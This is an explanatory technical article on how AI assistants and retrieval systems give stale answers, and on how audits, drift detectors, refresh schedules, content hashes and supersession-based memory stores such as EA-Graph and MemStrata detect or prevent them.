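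$$a \neq G(T) \quad \text{and} \quad a = G(T_{\text{eff}}).$$

Any other wrong answer counts as a reasoning error. If an answer uses data from several refreshes, $T_{\text{eff}}$ is the earliest of them.

Suppose 12 people in a sales team hold licences for a drawing program on 1 June. Two more people get licences on 10 June, and three people lose theirs on 20 June. On 29 June a manager asks how many people in the team have a licence. The right answer is 11.

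| Last refresh | System's answer | Right answer at last refresh | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 June | 11 | 11 | Correct |
| 1 June | 12 | 12 | Freshness error |
| 1 June | 13 | 12 | Reasoning error |
| 15 June | 12 | 14 | Reasoning error |

The last row shows why the second condition matters. The answer 12 was correct on 1 June, but the system read its data on 15 June, when the correct answer was 14. So old data can't explain the mistake, and a faster refresh might not fix it.

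The rule can miss stale answers that combine data of different ages. Suppose a licence cost £10 on 1 June and costs £11 now, and the manager asks for the team's total cost. A system that multiplies the 12 licences in its old copy by the current price gets £132. The right total was £120 on 1 June (12 licences at £10) and is £121 now (11 at £11), so the rule classifies £132 as a reasoning error even though the old licence count caused it.

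### Results with and without scheduled refresh

Singh and colleagues asked 180 questions about topics such as spending, possible savings and licence use. The answers came from four simulated sources: a database of purchases and usage, a database of users and current licences, an online service with a limit on requests, and a set of contracts. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra language model answered all the questions. The researchers checked that a system couldn't score well by always answering "zero" or "none"; doing so would have earned 1.7%.

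With scheduled refresh on, staleness did not grow with cache age (the time between building the stored copies and asking the questions), although they had expected it to.

| Freshness errors out of 180 | Cache age 1 day | 14 days | 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled refresh on | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Scheduled refresh off | 7 | not run | 45 |

When the system refreshed on schedule, it kept replacing its copies, so the date of the first copy hardly mattered. At a cache age of 28 days, its licence data was one day old and its price data five days old. The drop from 7 errors to 4 doesn't mean much, because four errors in 180 answers are compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 5.6%, and the 14-day run used a different model setting.

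Switching refresh off made no difference at one day, when the same seven questions failed either way. At 28 days it raised freshness errors from 4 to 45, a quarter of all answers. The full effect was probably slightly larger, because overall accuracy fell from 65.0% to 36.7%, a loss of about 51 right answers, while freshness errors rose by only 41. The other ten or so became reasoning errors, even though refresh was the only setting that changed. Answers that mixed old copies with live data, like the £132 total, may account for some of them.

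The second half of the paper traces each error to the kind of data behind it.

| Kind of data | Refresh interval | Errors at 28 days, refresh on | Errors at 28 days, refresh off |
|---|---|---|---|
| User status | 1 day | 0 | 15 |
| Licence assignments | 1 day | 0 | 10 |
| Prices | 7 days | 4 | 20 |
| Contract terms | 30 days | 0 | 0 |

Contract terms were 29 days old in both runs but caused no errors, because contracts rarely changed. Singh and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on both the refresh interval and how often the data changes.

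The log has 77 price changes and 605 licence reassignments, yet with refresh on, prices caused 14 of the 15 freshness errors across the three cache ages. All 14 were in questions about spending by cost centre, nine asking for a total and five asking which centre spent the most. A single price change can alter every total that includes the product, so a designer needs to know how many answers depend on each fact as well as how often it changes.

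The paper also warns that it can be misleading to count how often a system reads a copy whose refresh interval has run out. Its software counted zero such reads both with refresh on, because the system replaced every copy in time, and with refresh off, because the system never checked the intervals. A designer should therefore record when the system last refreshed each item.

ChurnBench gives good evidence that its refresh schedule prevented stale answers, but a real company can't use it to predict how many stale answers to expect. The data is synthetic, and the researchers set some rates of change by judgement. They tested one model in one field and didn't compare system designs. The accuracy figures also partly reflect unfinished set-up, because 109 of the 180 questions needed measures that the system had no prepared way to look up. The benchmark doesn't record confidence scores, so nobody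 can say how many of the 45 stale answers would have passed a threshold.

### Auditing a live system

A real company rarely has a complete log of changes. It can still compare a random sample of answers with the authoritative source, meaning the record that it treats as final. For the port, this might be the service's live configuration. A designer could run the audit weekly:

1. List every answer from the past week that passed the confidence threshold. Keep its score, the data behind it and the time of the last refresh.
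2. Draw 300 of these answers at random.
3. Find the right answer to each question in the authoritative source, as the source stood when the system replied.
4. For each wrong answer, check whether it was right at the last refresh. If it was, count it as stale.
5. Group the results by data age and kind of fact.

The fourth step needs a record of earlier data. Many databases and document stores keep old versions, but if the source doesn't, the designer can save the text that the system used. An answer that matches the saved text but not the current source is probably stale, although the text might have been wrong from the start.

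The sample has to be random because a system's own decisions can affect which of its mistakes are discovered. For example, a lender that learns only whether approved applicants repay never finds out which rejections were mistakes. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, explain that estimates from such records can be biased, while a random audit gives unbiased estimates but covers fewer cases. User complaints are a poor substitute for the same reason. A colleague who can't connect to port 8000 will complain, but a customer who reads last month's returns policy may believe it and say nothing.

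If a share $p$ of the week's answers is stale, the chance that 300 random checks find none is about

$$(1-p)^{300}.$$

If 1% of answers are stale, the probability of finding none in 300 checks is 0.049. So if the auditor finds none, the rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives about the same limit, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks with no stale answers. If three of the 300 answers are stale, the best estimate is 1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

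Splitting the sample into groups makes each group's estimate less precise. If 50 checks in a group find no stale answers, the upper limit on its stale rate is still almost 6%. It makes sense to check more answers in the groups most likely to go stale, then weight each group by its share of all answers when calculating the overall rate. Suppose 10% of an AI shop assistant's answers use price data more than a week old. An auditor checks 150 of these and 150 of the rest, and finds 15 stale answers in the first group and none in the second. The estimated overall rate is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0% = 1%. Dividing 15 by 300 would give 5%, which is far too high.

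The groups should reflect how quickly facts change. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) provides 4,031 questions labeled by how often their answers change, which a designer could use as a starting point. The labels also show whether that rate depends on the situation. For instance, the name of a country's leader may stay the same for years but needs closer attention in election week.

An audit also gives the designer an estimate of $s$, the share of originally right answers that still hold. Suppose that 264 of the 300 answers are right, 21 are stale and 15 are wrong for other reasons. Then

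$$s = \frac{264}{264 + 21} \approx 0.93.$$

If stale answers are equally common at every confidence score, no threshold can raise accuracy above about 93%. A larger audit could test that assumption by checking whether stale answers are more common at high scores than at lower ones.

The 1% limit applies only to the week the auditor sampled. A new price list can make hundreds of answers stale overnight, even after a clean audit the week before. The authoritative source can also be wrong. An auditor checking against the bakery's website would have approved the six o'clock closing time on the day the oven broke, so for facts like this the auditor occasionally needs to phone the shop.

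### Monitors that watch questions and scores

Between audits, a designer can run software that raises an alarm when something seems to have changed. Many of these monitors track the questions or the confidence scores so that nobody has to check answers. They miss a change in the correct answers if the questions and scores stay the same.

Solozobov (2026) demonstrated this with 1.37 million loan records in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*. Four monitors tracked the applicants' details, the model's scores, its confidence and the entropy of its predictions. When Solozobov altered only the loan outcomes, all four showed exactly zero change. This result was inevitable because none of the monitors used the outcomes, and Solozobov presents it as a check on the reasoning.

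A designer might hope that thousands of scores together would reveal what one score can't. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, proves that they don't. The proof uses the total variation distance $\delta$ between a batch of inputs from before the change and a batch from after it. For any alarm that depends only on those inputs,

$$P(\text{false alarm}) + P(\text{missed change}) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

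When only the right answers change, $\delta$ is zero, and the alarm can do no better than a random guess. Sanderink also tested the idea on images. Pooled scores detected a change in image quality with an AUROC of 0.955, but when only the labels changed, the AUROC was exactly 0.500.

These monitors can help when a change in the facts also changes what people ask. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) calls this mixture drift and notes that it can be detected without checked answers. After the port move, colleagues might start asking why port 8000 refuses connections. The monitor would then detect the unusual questions, but only after the stale answer had caused trouble.

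Some monitoring methods use the model's own estimates for predictions that haven't been checked yet. Prati and de Faria, for example, count each one using the model's calibrated probabilities until the right answer arrives. They note that any calibration error biases the result. Staleness causes this kind of error. In the earlier example with 800 answers, a dashboard that relied on the scores would show 760 right answers when only 669 were still right.

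### Monitors that watch checked answers

A monitor can detect stale answers if someone supplies the correct ones for comparison. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) notes that most drift detectors, which look for changes that make answers stale, work from a running list of right and wrong predictions.

The Drift Detection Method (DDM) is the most widely used, according to *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020). It tracks the error rate $p$ among the $n$ answers checked so far and the standard deviation $s_p = \sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. It remembers the values of both from the point when their sum was lowest. In its usual form, it gives a warning when

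$$p + s_p \ge p_{\min} + 2s_{\min}$$

and raises an alarm when the 2 becomes a 3.

Suppose 50 of the first 1,000 checked answers are wrong, and the error rate then jumps from 5% to 16.4%, as it did when 12% of the facts changed in the earlier example. DDM raises its alarm after about 135 more checked answers. If the company checks 5% of all answers, the system gives about 2,700 answers between the jump and the alarm, and more than 400 of them are wrong.

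Adaptive Windowing (ADWIN) keeps a variable-length list of recent results. It compares older results with newer ones and drops the older ones when the difference is too large to be due to chance. It therefore depends less than DDM on a long history of good results.

Both methods can raise an alarm when the facts haven't changed but the questions have. If a sale brings in more questions about prices, and price answers are wrong more often than other answers, the overall error rate rises. Prati and de Faria address a similar problem in classification by tracking each class separately. An assistant's designer could do the same for each kind of fact.

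How soon these methods can react depends on how quickly the right answers arrive. Solozobov gives delays of 30 to 180 days for fraud cases and 12 to 36 months for consumer loans. Reference data is usually easier, because the new port number is in the live configuration as soon as the engineer changes it. The delay then depends mostly on how often someone checks the configuration.

Infrequent checks can still cause a long wait. Prati and de Faria derive the number of cases that a monitor must cover to have a good chance of including one checked example of a rare class. Treating stale answers as the rare class gives

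$$W \ge \Delta + \frac{\ln(1/\epsilon)}{-\ln(1-pb)},$$

where $p$ is the share of answers that are stale, $b$ is the share that the company checks at random, $\Delta$ is the delay in answers and $\epsilon$ is the acceptable chance of finding none. If 1% of answers are stale, the company checks 5%, and each check finishes 200 answers later, it takes about 6,200 answers to have a 95% chance of finding even one stale answer.

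### Adjusting the cut-off as errors arrive

Adaptive conformal inference uses checked errors to correct the system as well as to monitor it. Ordinary conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers using a fixed cut-off. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, change the cut-off after each result. If $\alpha$ is the target miss rate and $\alpha_t$ is the current setting, then

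$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 if it didn't. The step size $\gamma$ controls how fast the system reacts. With a target miss rate of 10% and the paper's step size of 0.005, a miss lowers the setting by 0.0045 and makes later sets larger. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

Gibbs and Candès prove that the long-run miss rate approaches the target however the data changes. After $T$ checked answers, the gap is at most

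$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

If the setting starts at 0.1, this guarantees a miss rate within about 18 percentage points of the target after 1,000 checked answers and within 1.8 points after 10,000. The actual gap may be much smaller, but the guarantee alone is of little use to a company that checks 300 answers a week.

The method also doesn't find the new fact. After enough misses, the port assistant might return a set of several port numbers, or even every possible port. This would lower the miss rate, and a designer could treat a large set as a reason to ask a person. Someone would still have to find out that the service had moved to 8080.

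In the original method, the right answer arrives before the next update. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, study what happens when it arrives $\tau$ steps late. The update becomes

$$\alpha_{t+\tau} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

With a delay of five steps, the setting at step 6 depends on the result at step 1, not on the results at steps 2 to 5. In effect, the system runs five separate corrections in turn and updates each one only once every five steps.

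El Halabi and Brandt compare the feedback delay, $\tau$, with $L$, the time over which past errors remain informative. If checks take ten days and an error is informative for about five, the ratio $\tau/L$ is 2, and much of the feedback comes too late to help. In simulations, the ratio predicted performance well for one kind of gradually fading pattern and less well for two others. It doesn't apply to a single abrupt change, such as a port move, because there is no steady pattern to estimate $L$ from.

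### Checking for an alarm every day

Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. A designer who tests for a rise in errors every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) proposes an alarm for RAG systems that stays reliable however often someone checks it.

The method works like a series of bets that the system makes more errors than it should. The bettor starts with $E_0 = 1$, and each checked answer changes the total:

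$$E_t = E_{t-1}\bigl(1 + \lambda_t(M_t - b_t)\bigr).$$

Here $M_t$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, $b_t$ is the acceptable error rate, and $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet, which the designer fixes before seeing the result. If the acceptable rate is 5% and the bet is 2, each error multiplies the total by 2.9 and each right answer multiplies it by 0.9. While the true error rate is 5% or less, the total doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, provided that the 5% limit is sound. Three errors in a row at the start would take the total to 24 and set off the alarm. At an error rate of 16.4%, a typical run would reach 20 after about 35 checked answers.

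With a fixed bet, months of good results shrink the total and delay the next alarm. In their simulations, Dubey and Huo adjust the bet using past results. They tested the alarm on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, using scores from Qwen2.5 models. The alarm went off within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs with a harmful change and in none of the 222 runs without one. In these tests, the alarm had the right answer to every question, but a company that checks 5% of its answers would need 100,000 answers to get 5,000 checks.

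### Detecting changed answers without checking them

Several recent methods try to detect harmful changes without new correct answers. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) trains a second model on past cases to predict where the main model will make large errors, then uses these predictions in place of real errors. This can work if the new errors resemble the old ones, for example if a model has always done badly on blurred images and more of them start to arrive. It can't detect the port move, because the move leaves the second model's inputs unchanged.

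Other methods depend on the inputs and the right answers changing together. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) notes that such detectors fail when the inputs stay the same. Semi-supervised detectors depend less on this, but someone has to check at least some of the answers.

Comparing models' answers doesn't help when they all read the same old note, but it is more useful when one of them has newer data. An assistant that had read about the migration would answer 8080, and the disagreement would give the designer a reason to check.

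Partial evidence can also arrive before the full answer. Sanderink's stock-ranking model makes 20-day forecasts, and a monitor that used early returns raised its alarm a median of 25 trading days sooner than one that used past results. The test covered at most 100 US stocks in a historical simulation, so the size of the gain may not carry over. An assistant's designer could look for similar evidence, such as a rise in failed connections to port 8000. Those failures would show that someone should look up the port number, though they wouldn't reveal the new one.

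## Keeping the reference data current

Audits and alarms find stale answers after a system has given them. A designer can prevent many of those answers by keeping the reference data up to date, and the best method depends on what the designer can find out about changes to the data. A designer who knows roughly how often facts change can set a refresh schedule. If a source announces its changes, the system can fetch data when something has changed. If a store holds both old and new records, the system needs a rule for deciding which one replaces the other.

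### Choosing a refresh interval

Scheduled refresh cut ChurnBench's stale answers from 45 to 4, but a designer still has to choose the interval. The usual model treats changes as a Poisson process, in which a change is equally likely at any moment, however long ago the last one happened. If a fact changes $\lambda$ times a day on average, the chance that a copy is still current $u$ days after the system fetched it is $e^{-\lambda u}$. If the system fetches a new copy every $T$ days and questions arrive evenly in between, the average chance that the copy is current is

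$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T e^{-\lambda u}\,du = \frac{1-e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda T}.$$

The stale share is whatever remains:

$$\text{stale share} = 1 - \frac{1-e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda T} \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2} \quad \text{when } \lambda T \text{ is small.}$$

The approximation works because the chance of a change during the interval is about $\lambda T$, and the change comes halfway through on average, so the copy is wrong for the remaining half.

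Here are the results for a record that changes every 100 days on average:

| Refresh interval | Stale share | Approximation | Chance of being stale just before a refresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 7 days | 3.4% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| 30 days | 13.6% | 15% | 25.9% |
| 100 days | 36.8% | 50% | 63.2% |

With a 30-day interval, only 86.4% of the copies are current on average. If staleness is equally common at every confidence score, no threshold can then give 90% accuracy. A designer can also use the approximation to choose the interval. To keep the stale share below 1%, the interval should be about $2 \times 0.01 / \lambda$, which is two days for this record.

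The designer can estimate $\lambda$ by comparing each new copy with the previous one, but counting the differences underestimates it. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2025) points out that a comparison may reveal only whether the data changed since the last visit. Two changes between checks then count as one. Under the Poisson model, if a share $d$ of the checks find a difference, then $\lambda = -\ln(1-d)/T$. If half of weekly checks find a difference, the rate is about 0.69 changes a week, not 0.5.

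The Poisson model fits some real data well. In *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, Cho and Garcia-Molina fetched about 720,000 pages from 270 popular websites every day for four months in 1999. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely followed the model's prediction. But daily visits couldn't show what happened within a day, and the researchers acknowledge that the model may not fit pages with a regular update schedule. If a railway is known to publish its timetables on Sundays, a travel app should fetch the new one on Sunday instead of using the formula.

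Evenly spaced visits work best when changes are random. Cho and Garcia-Molina calculate that when the number of visits equals the average number of changes, regular spacing keeps 63% of copies current, while visiting an item picked at random each time keeps only 50% current.

### Dividing a limited number of visits

Fetching everything constantly is rarely possible, because sources limit requests and each request takes time or money. Cho and Garcia-Molina prove that fetching every item equally often is always at least as good as the more obvious policy of fetching each item in proportion to how often it changes, and better whenever the items change at different rates.

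They illustrate the best schedule with five items that change between one and five times a day and a total budget of five visits a day. The bottom row of the table shows the result of the formula above for each schedule.

| Changes per day | Equal visits | Proportional visits | Most copies current | Least time out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.15 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.36 | 0.97 |
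| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.35 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 0.00 | 1.09 |
| **Share of copies current** | **36.5%** | **31.7%** | **37.4%** | **36.2%** |

The schedule that keeps the most copies current never visits the fastest-changing item. A simpler example in the paper shows why. One item changes once a day and another changes once every ninth of a day, each at an unknown moment in that period, and there is time for only one visit. At midday, a visit to the slow item has a 50% chance of correcting its copy for the remaining half day, an expected gain of a quarter of a day. A visit to the fast item has the same chance of correcting its copy, but only for one eighteenth of a day, an expected gain of one thirty-sixth of a day.

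Skipping the fast item adds less than one percentage point over equal visits in the five-item example. Avoiding proportional visits matters much more. Cho and Garcia-Molina estimated the effect on 100 million web pages, using rates of change from their 1999 data and an average of one visit per page per month. Proportional visits kept 12% of copies current, equal visits 57% and the best schedule 62%. The proportional schedule did badly because more than 80% of its visits went to pages that changed every day, and most of those copies were soon wrong again.

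The answer changes if the designer cares about how long a copy has been wrong. An item that nobody visits keeps getting further out of date, so the schedule in the last column visits the fastest-changing item most often, though only slightly more than the others. For many assistants, the share of current copies matters more, because a port number that went out of date yesterday is as useless as one that went out of date last year. A stock level, by contrast, may still be useful when it is an hour out of date.

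Giving up on refreshing an item makes sense only if the system also stops answering from the old copy. In ChurnBench, the fastest-changing data was the record of software use, which made up 54,000 of the 56,370 logged events. Singh and colleagues had the system query the source at question time instead of storing a copy. Where possible, a live lookup is usually the best way to handle data that changes faster than the system can copy it.

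Cho and Garcia-Molina's calculation gives every item equal weight. *Online Algorithms for Estimating Change Rates of Web Pages* (2020) describes later work that favours important pages, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues weight each page by how often people request it. The designer of an assistant could weight each fact by the number of answers that depend on it. A product price that appears in every spending total would then be checked more often than its rate of change alone would justify.

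### Update notices

Checking sources on a fixed schedule wastes visits on data that hasn't changed. Busa-Fekete and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 53% of visits by major search engines find an unchanged page. Some websites therefore send notices when their content changes, or list recent changes in a file called a sitemap.

These notices are often wrong. Busa-Fekete and colleagues checked the sitemap notices for pages that earlier researchers had assumed to have perfect notices. Fewer than 20% of the notices matched a real change, and fewer than half of the real changes came with a notice. Notices were better across a wider set of pages, but very few pages scored above 0.8 on both measures. Part of the problem is that people disagree about what counts as a change. A website may send a notice when it replaces an advert or corrects a typo, changes that a search engine's operators would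 prefer to ignore.

Unreliable notices can still help. Let $Q$ be the share of notices that reflect a real change (precision) and $R$ the share of changes that trigger a notice (recall). If $u$ days have passed since the last fetch and $n$ notices have arrived, the paper's formula for the chance that the copy is current can be written as

$$P(\text{current}) = e^{-(1-R)\lambda u}\,(1-Q)^n.$$

The exponential term covers changes that nobody announced, and each notice multiplies the result by the chance that it was a false alarm. Take the record that changes every 100 days, with a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.5:

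| Ten days after the last fetch | Chance that the copy is current |
|---|---|
| The source doesn't send notices | 90.5% |
| No notice has arrived | 95.1% |
| One notice has arrived | 76.1% |
| Three notices have arrived | 48.7% |

In this example, each notice lowers the chance as much as 45 days of waiting would. Busa-Fekete and colleagues prove that an optimal schedule can treat notices this way. It takes the time since the page was last fetched, adds a fixed number of days for each notice, and fetches the page again when the total reaches that page's limit.

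A period without notices is reassuring only if the notices are working. With perfect recall, the formula would give a 100% chance that the copy is current after any such period, even if no notices arrived because the program that sends them had crashed. A designer should therefore set a maximum refresh interval even for a source with excellent notices.

### Version numbers and content hashes

A system can also look for changes itself. Some sources increase a version number whenever someone edits a record, so the system only has to compare that number with the one it stored. If there is no version number, it can compare content hashes, which are short codes computed from the record's text. Changing even one character almost always changes the code.

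The system normally has to fetch a document's text to compute its hash, but it can skip reindexing the document if the hash is unchanged. If the source publishes its own hashes, the system can also skip downloading unchanged documents.

A system can also use hashes to detect outdated stored answers. The shop assistant kept sending a cached reply with the old returns period. If it had saved the policy's hash with the reply, it could have compared that hash with the current one and discarded the reply when the two differed. The same method works for a stored total, as long as the system keeps a hash for every record that went into it.

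Hashing a whole document can flag too many answers as out of date. Correcting a typo on page 1 of a handbook would invalidate every answer drawn from the other pages. Hashing each paragraph or table entry separately avoids most of these false alarms, but the system then has to track which pieces each answer used.

### How EA-Graph handles changed sources

*EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) applies this idea to coding agents, AI systems that write and maintain software over many sessions. An agent may check that some code matches a reference and record the match. If someone later changes one value in a table that the code reads, the software still compiles, so no error message warns the next agent that the recorded claim is now false.

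EA-Graph links each claim to the exact values and code that the agent used to check it, and stores a hash of each piece. It gives each fact two separate labels:

- **Evidence** is unknown, partial or proven.
- **Freshness** is fresh or stale, depending on whether the hash still matches.

An answer that depends on several facts gets the weakest of their evidence labels. If any of those facts is stale, the system refuses the query and lists what changed, even if every fact was labeled proven.

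Because EA-Graph keeps the labels apart, strong evidence can't make up for a changed source. A single confidence score could allow this. If a designer subtracted 0.04 from the score of any answer whose source had changed, an answer that started at 0.95 would still pass a threshold of 0.9.

The system also allows for claims that nobody can check. In the paper's example, code uses a table with a base rate of 0.10 and a VIP rate of 0.80. A new version of the reference has the same base rate but no VIP rate. The claim about the base rate still holds, but the one about the VIP rate becomes "unprovable". The agent keeps the working code with the last verified VIP rate because it has no basis for choosing another.

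To test the design, Hsu and colleagues generated seven software projects, each with 96 behaviours that an agent had already verified. They then changed about 18 data definitions and one piece of logic in each project's reference, and withheld three definitions. The agent had to classify every behaviour as unaffected, affected or unprovable. About 17 of the 96 needed a new verdict, but a check of whole files would have flagged about 88.

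The agents worked with EA-Graph, with prose notes about what they had verified, or with no notes. The table gives the median F1 score (1 is perfect) for finding the claims that no longer held.

| Memory | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| EA-Graph | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prose notes | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| No notes | 0.29 | 1.00 |

EA-Graph helped the smaller model, Haiku, in all seven projects (p = 0.016). Sonnet did almost as well without EA-Graph as with it, so the differences were not statistically significant. Sonnet often rebuilt the missing information by comparing the new reference with the data in the code it was maintaining.

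The conditions favoured EA-Graph. Its memory started each session with a complete and correct record of every behaviour, and the task was close to the query its software answers directly. In 13 of 14 sessions, the agent reported exactly the list EA-Graph gave it. In the other session, Haiku reasoned its way to dropping most of the correct warnings and scored 0.36. The researchers ran each combination of model, memory and project only once.

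The tests also didn't cover the partial and unknown evidence labels, or answers that combine several facts. The results therefore support checking small pieces of content with hashes, but they provide little evidence about the full system of labels.

If the source keeps its old versions, simply comparing them with the current one may be enough. In 19 of 24 sessions in an early round, the system found the previous version of the reference and compared it with the new one, and all three kinds of memory performed about the same. Hsu and colleagues removed the version history from later rounds so that they could test memory.

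### What a hash can't detect

A hash detects when a document changes but misses changes in the world it describes. When the engineer moved the service to port 8080 without writing a new note, the old note kept the same text and therefore the same hash. The bakery's web page also stayed the same on the day the oven broke. In both cases, EA-Graph would label the record fresh.

It helps to attach the hash to whatever changes first when the fact changes. For the port, that is the service's live configuration, which the engineer has to edit to move the service. A note about the port is a poor choice because the service works whether or not anyone updates the note. Some facts, such as whether the bakery's oven is working, may have no such record.

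Changes can also go unnoticed when a link is missing. If an answer depends on two tables but the system has a hash for only one, it won't detect a change in the other. Hsu and colleagues suggest comparing two independently produced lists, one of the data the code reads and one of the data the agent consulted when it checked the claim. Anything only on the first list needs a hash.

### Replacing outdated facts

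Hashes work best when a new value overwrites the old one. Many AI memory systems instead add each new note to a growing collection, so a search for the service's port may return both the old number and the new one.

One tempting solution is to compare each new note with the existing ones, and to replace any that it contradicts. But similarity between embeddings can't reliably identify a contradiction. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, Neeraj Yadav measured the similarity of 98 pairs of notes:

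| Relationship of the new note to the old one | Pairs | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats it in other words | 32 | 0.800 |
| Contradicts it | 22 | 0.812 |
| Adds detail to it | 22 | 0.938 |
| Covers something new | 22 | 0.477 |

Contradictions scored slightly higher than duplicates, because changing 8000 to 8080 alters a sentence less than rephrasing it. The gap of 0.012 means little with so few pairs, but the two groups clearly overlap.

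The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.5926, where 0.5 is chance. According to the abstract, this measures how well similarity separates contradictions from duplicates, but according to the results section, it measures how well similarity separates duplicates from all the other pairs. The results section must be right. AUROC is the share of pairings in which the higher score goes to the expected side, with ties counting as half. Matching 32 duplicates with 22 contradictions gives 704 pairings, and no count out of 704 rounds to 0.5926. Matching the 32 duplicates with all 66 other pairs gives 2,112 pairings, which can produce that figure.

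The abstract's conclusion still holds after the correction. Duplicates almost always scored higher than notes on something new, but they scored higher than notes that added detail in only about 31% of comparisons. Since the overall figure is 0.59, the AUROC for duplicates against contradictions must be close to 0.5.

Yadav's alternative, MemStrata, uses supersession, which means replacing one recorded fact with a newer one on the same matter. It processes each new note as follows:

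1. A language model turns the note into a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the service", "listens on port" and "8080".
2. Software looks for a current record with the same subject and relation.
3. If the existing record has a different object, the software marks the end of that record's validity interval, links it to its replacement and adds the new record.
4. If the object is the same, the note is a duplicate. If there is no matching record, the software stores the note as a new fact.

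The system keeps old records as history but searches only the current ones when someone asks a question. The matching step depends on the language model describing the subject and relation the same way each time, but not on similarity or a model's judgement. Notes that don't fit the pattern go through a separate process that uses similarity and a language model.

### How well MemStrata works

Yadav tested MemStrata on pairs of statements that were identical except for one value, such as a timeout of 1,800 seconds and a later one of 3,600. No statement contained a word like "old" or "deprecated", which could have given away the answer. When Yadav removed an "outdated" label from an earlier test, the accuracy of a RAG system with an added ranking step fell by 14 percentage points, while MemStrata's fell by 4.

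The table shows how often each system gave the outdated value.

| What changed | Scenarios | RAG, allowed to decline | RAG, forced to answer | MemStrata, forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names and locations in code | 30 | 10% | 40% | 3% |
| Configuration values | 20 | 5% | 35% | 0% |
| Software versions | 20 | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Web service interfaces | 20 | 30% | 35% | 0% |

When RAG was free to decline, it gave fewer outdated answers, but it answered only 20% to 43% of all the questions correctly. MemStrata answered 95% to 100% of them correctly under the same conditions. When RAG had to answer, it did best on questions about software versions, probably because the model could guess that the higher number was newer.

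Supersession seems to have made the difference. When Yadav switched it off and left most of the system unchanged, average accuracy across the four tests fell from 99% to 33%, almost the same as plain RAG. On two tests without changed facts, MemStrata scored 82% and 30%, against 86% and 30% for RAG, so it lost little accuracy by managing its records this way.

These results come from a small and favourable test. The statements follow simple templates, each with one value that can change. Zero outdated answers in 20 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. All the answers came from one model with 7 billion parameters. Yadav also works for the company that sells MemStrata. The comparison leaves out the obvious alternative of showing the model when the system recorded each note. Without dates, plain RAG had little chance of identifying the current value.

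Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity on Real Software Histories*, repeated the test with changes from real software projects. RAG gave the outdated value 36% to 38% of the time when it had to answer, while MemStrata did so at most 1.5% of the time. But Yadav kept only 130 of the 707 code fixes, or 18%, because MemStrata had to be able to match the old and new values. Yadav also rewrote each one as a short sentence in a fixed format. The test therefore shows that the rule works on real values once someone has put them into a format it can process.

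In a test in the original paper where the changed facts appeared in free prose, MemStrata matched old and new values in only about 44% of cases. Its accuracy was 62%, lower than the 74% for RAG with the ranking step. Yadav considered this test flawed and left it out of the main results, but many company documents are closer to free prose than to his templates.

Small details in the matching rule can also leave outdated facts in place. MemStrata originally ignored capitalization and punctuation when comparing values. If a project changed the path "/API" to "/api", the system treated the new value as a duplicate and kept the old one. Yadav found and fixed this during the second study.

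When a fact can have several values, an update can also retire a record that is still correct. Suppose an assistant records that a patient takes penicillin and later that she takes amoxicillin. A rule that allows only one medication per patient would retire the penicillin record, even if she takes both. Designers need to decide in advance which relations allow only one value at a time.

### When an old fact arrives late

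MemStrata's tests always present the older value first, so the most recent arrival is always right. Real documents often arrive out of order. For example, the engineer moves the service to port 8080 on 9 June and writes a note the same day. On 11 June, a colleague uploads an old handbook page that gives the port as 8000.

| Port | True from | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 8080 | 9 June | 9 June |
| 8000 | 4 May | 11 June |

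A rule that keeps the most recently recorded value replaces 8080 with 8000. The assistant has the right answer on 10 June and loses it on 11 June because someone added a document. The record also looks new, so checking its recording date would make the wrong answer seem more trustworthy.

To avoid this, a store can record both when each fact was true in the world and when the database stored it. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) calls these valid time and transaction time. The system can then sort records on the same matter by when they became true, and end each one when the next begins. *SodaMem* (2026) uses a version of this rule, ending the old fact's validity when the new fact takes effect. In the port example, the 8000 record is marked valid from 4 May to 9 June, and 8080 stays current.

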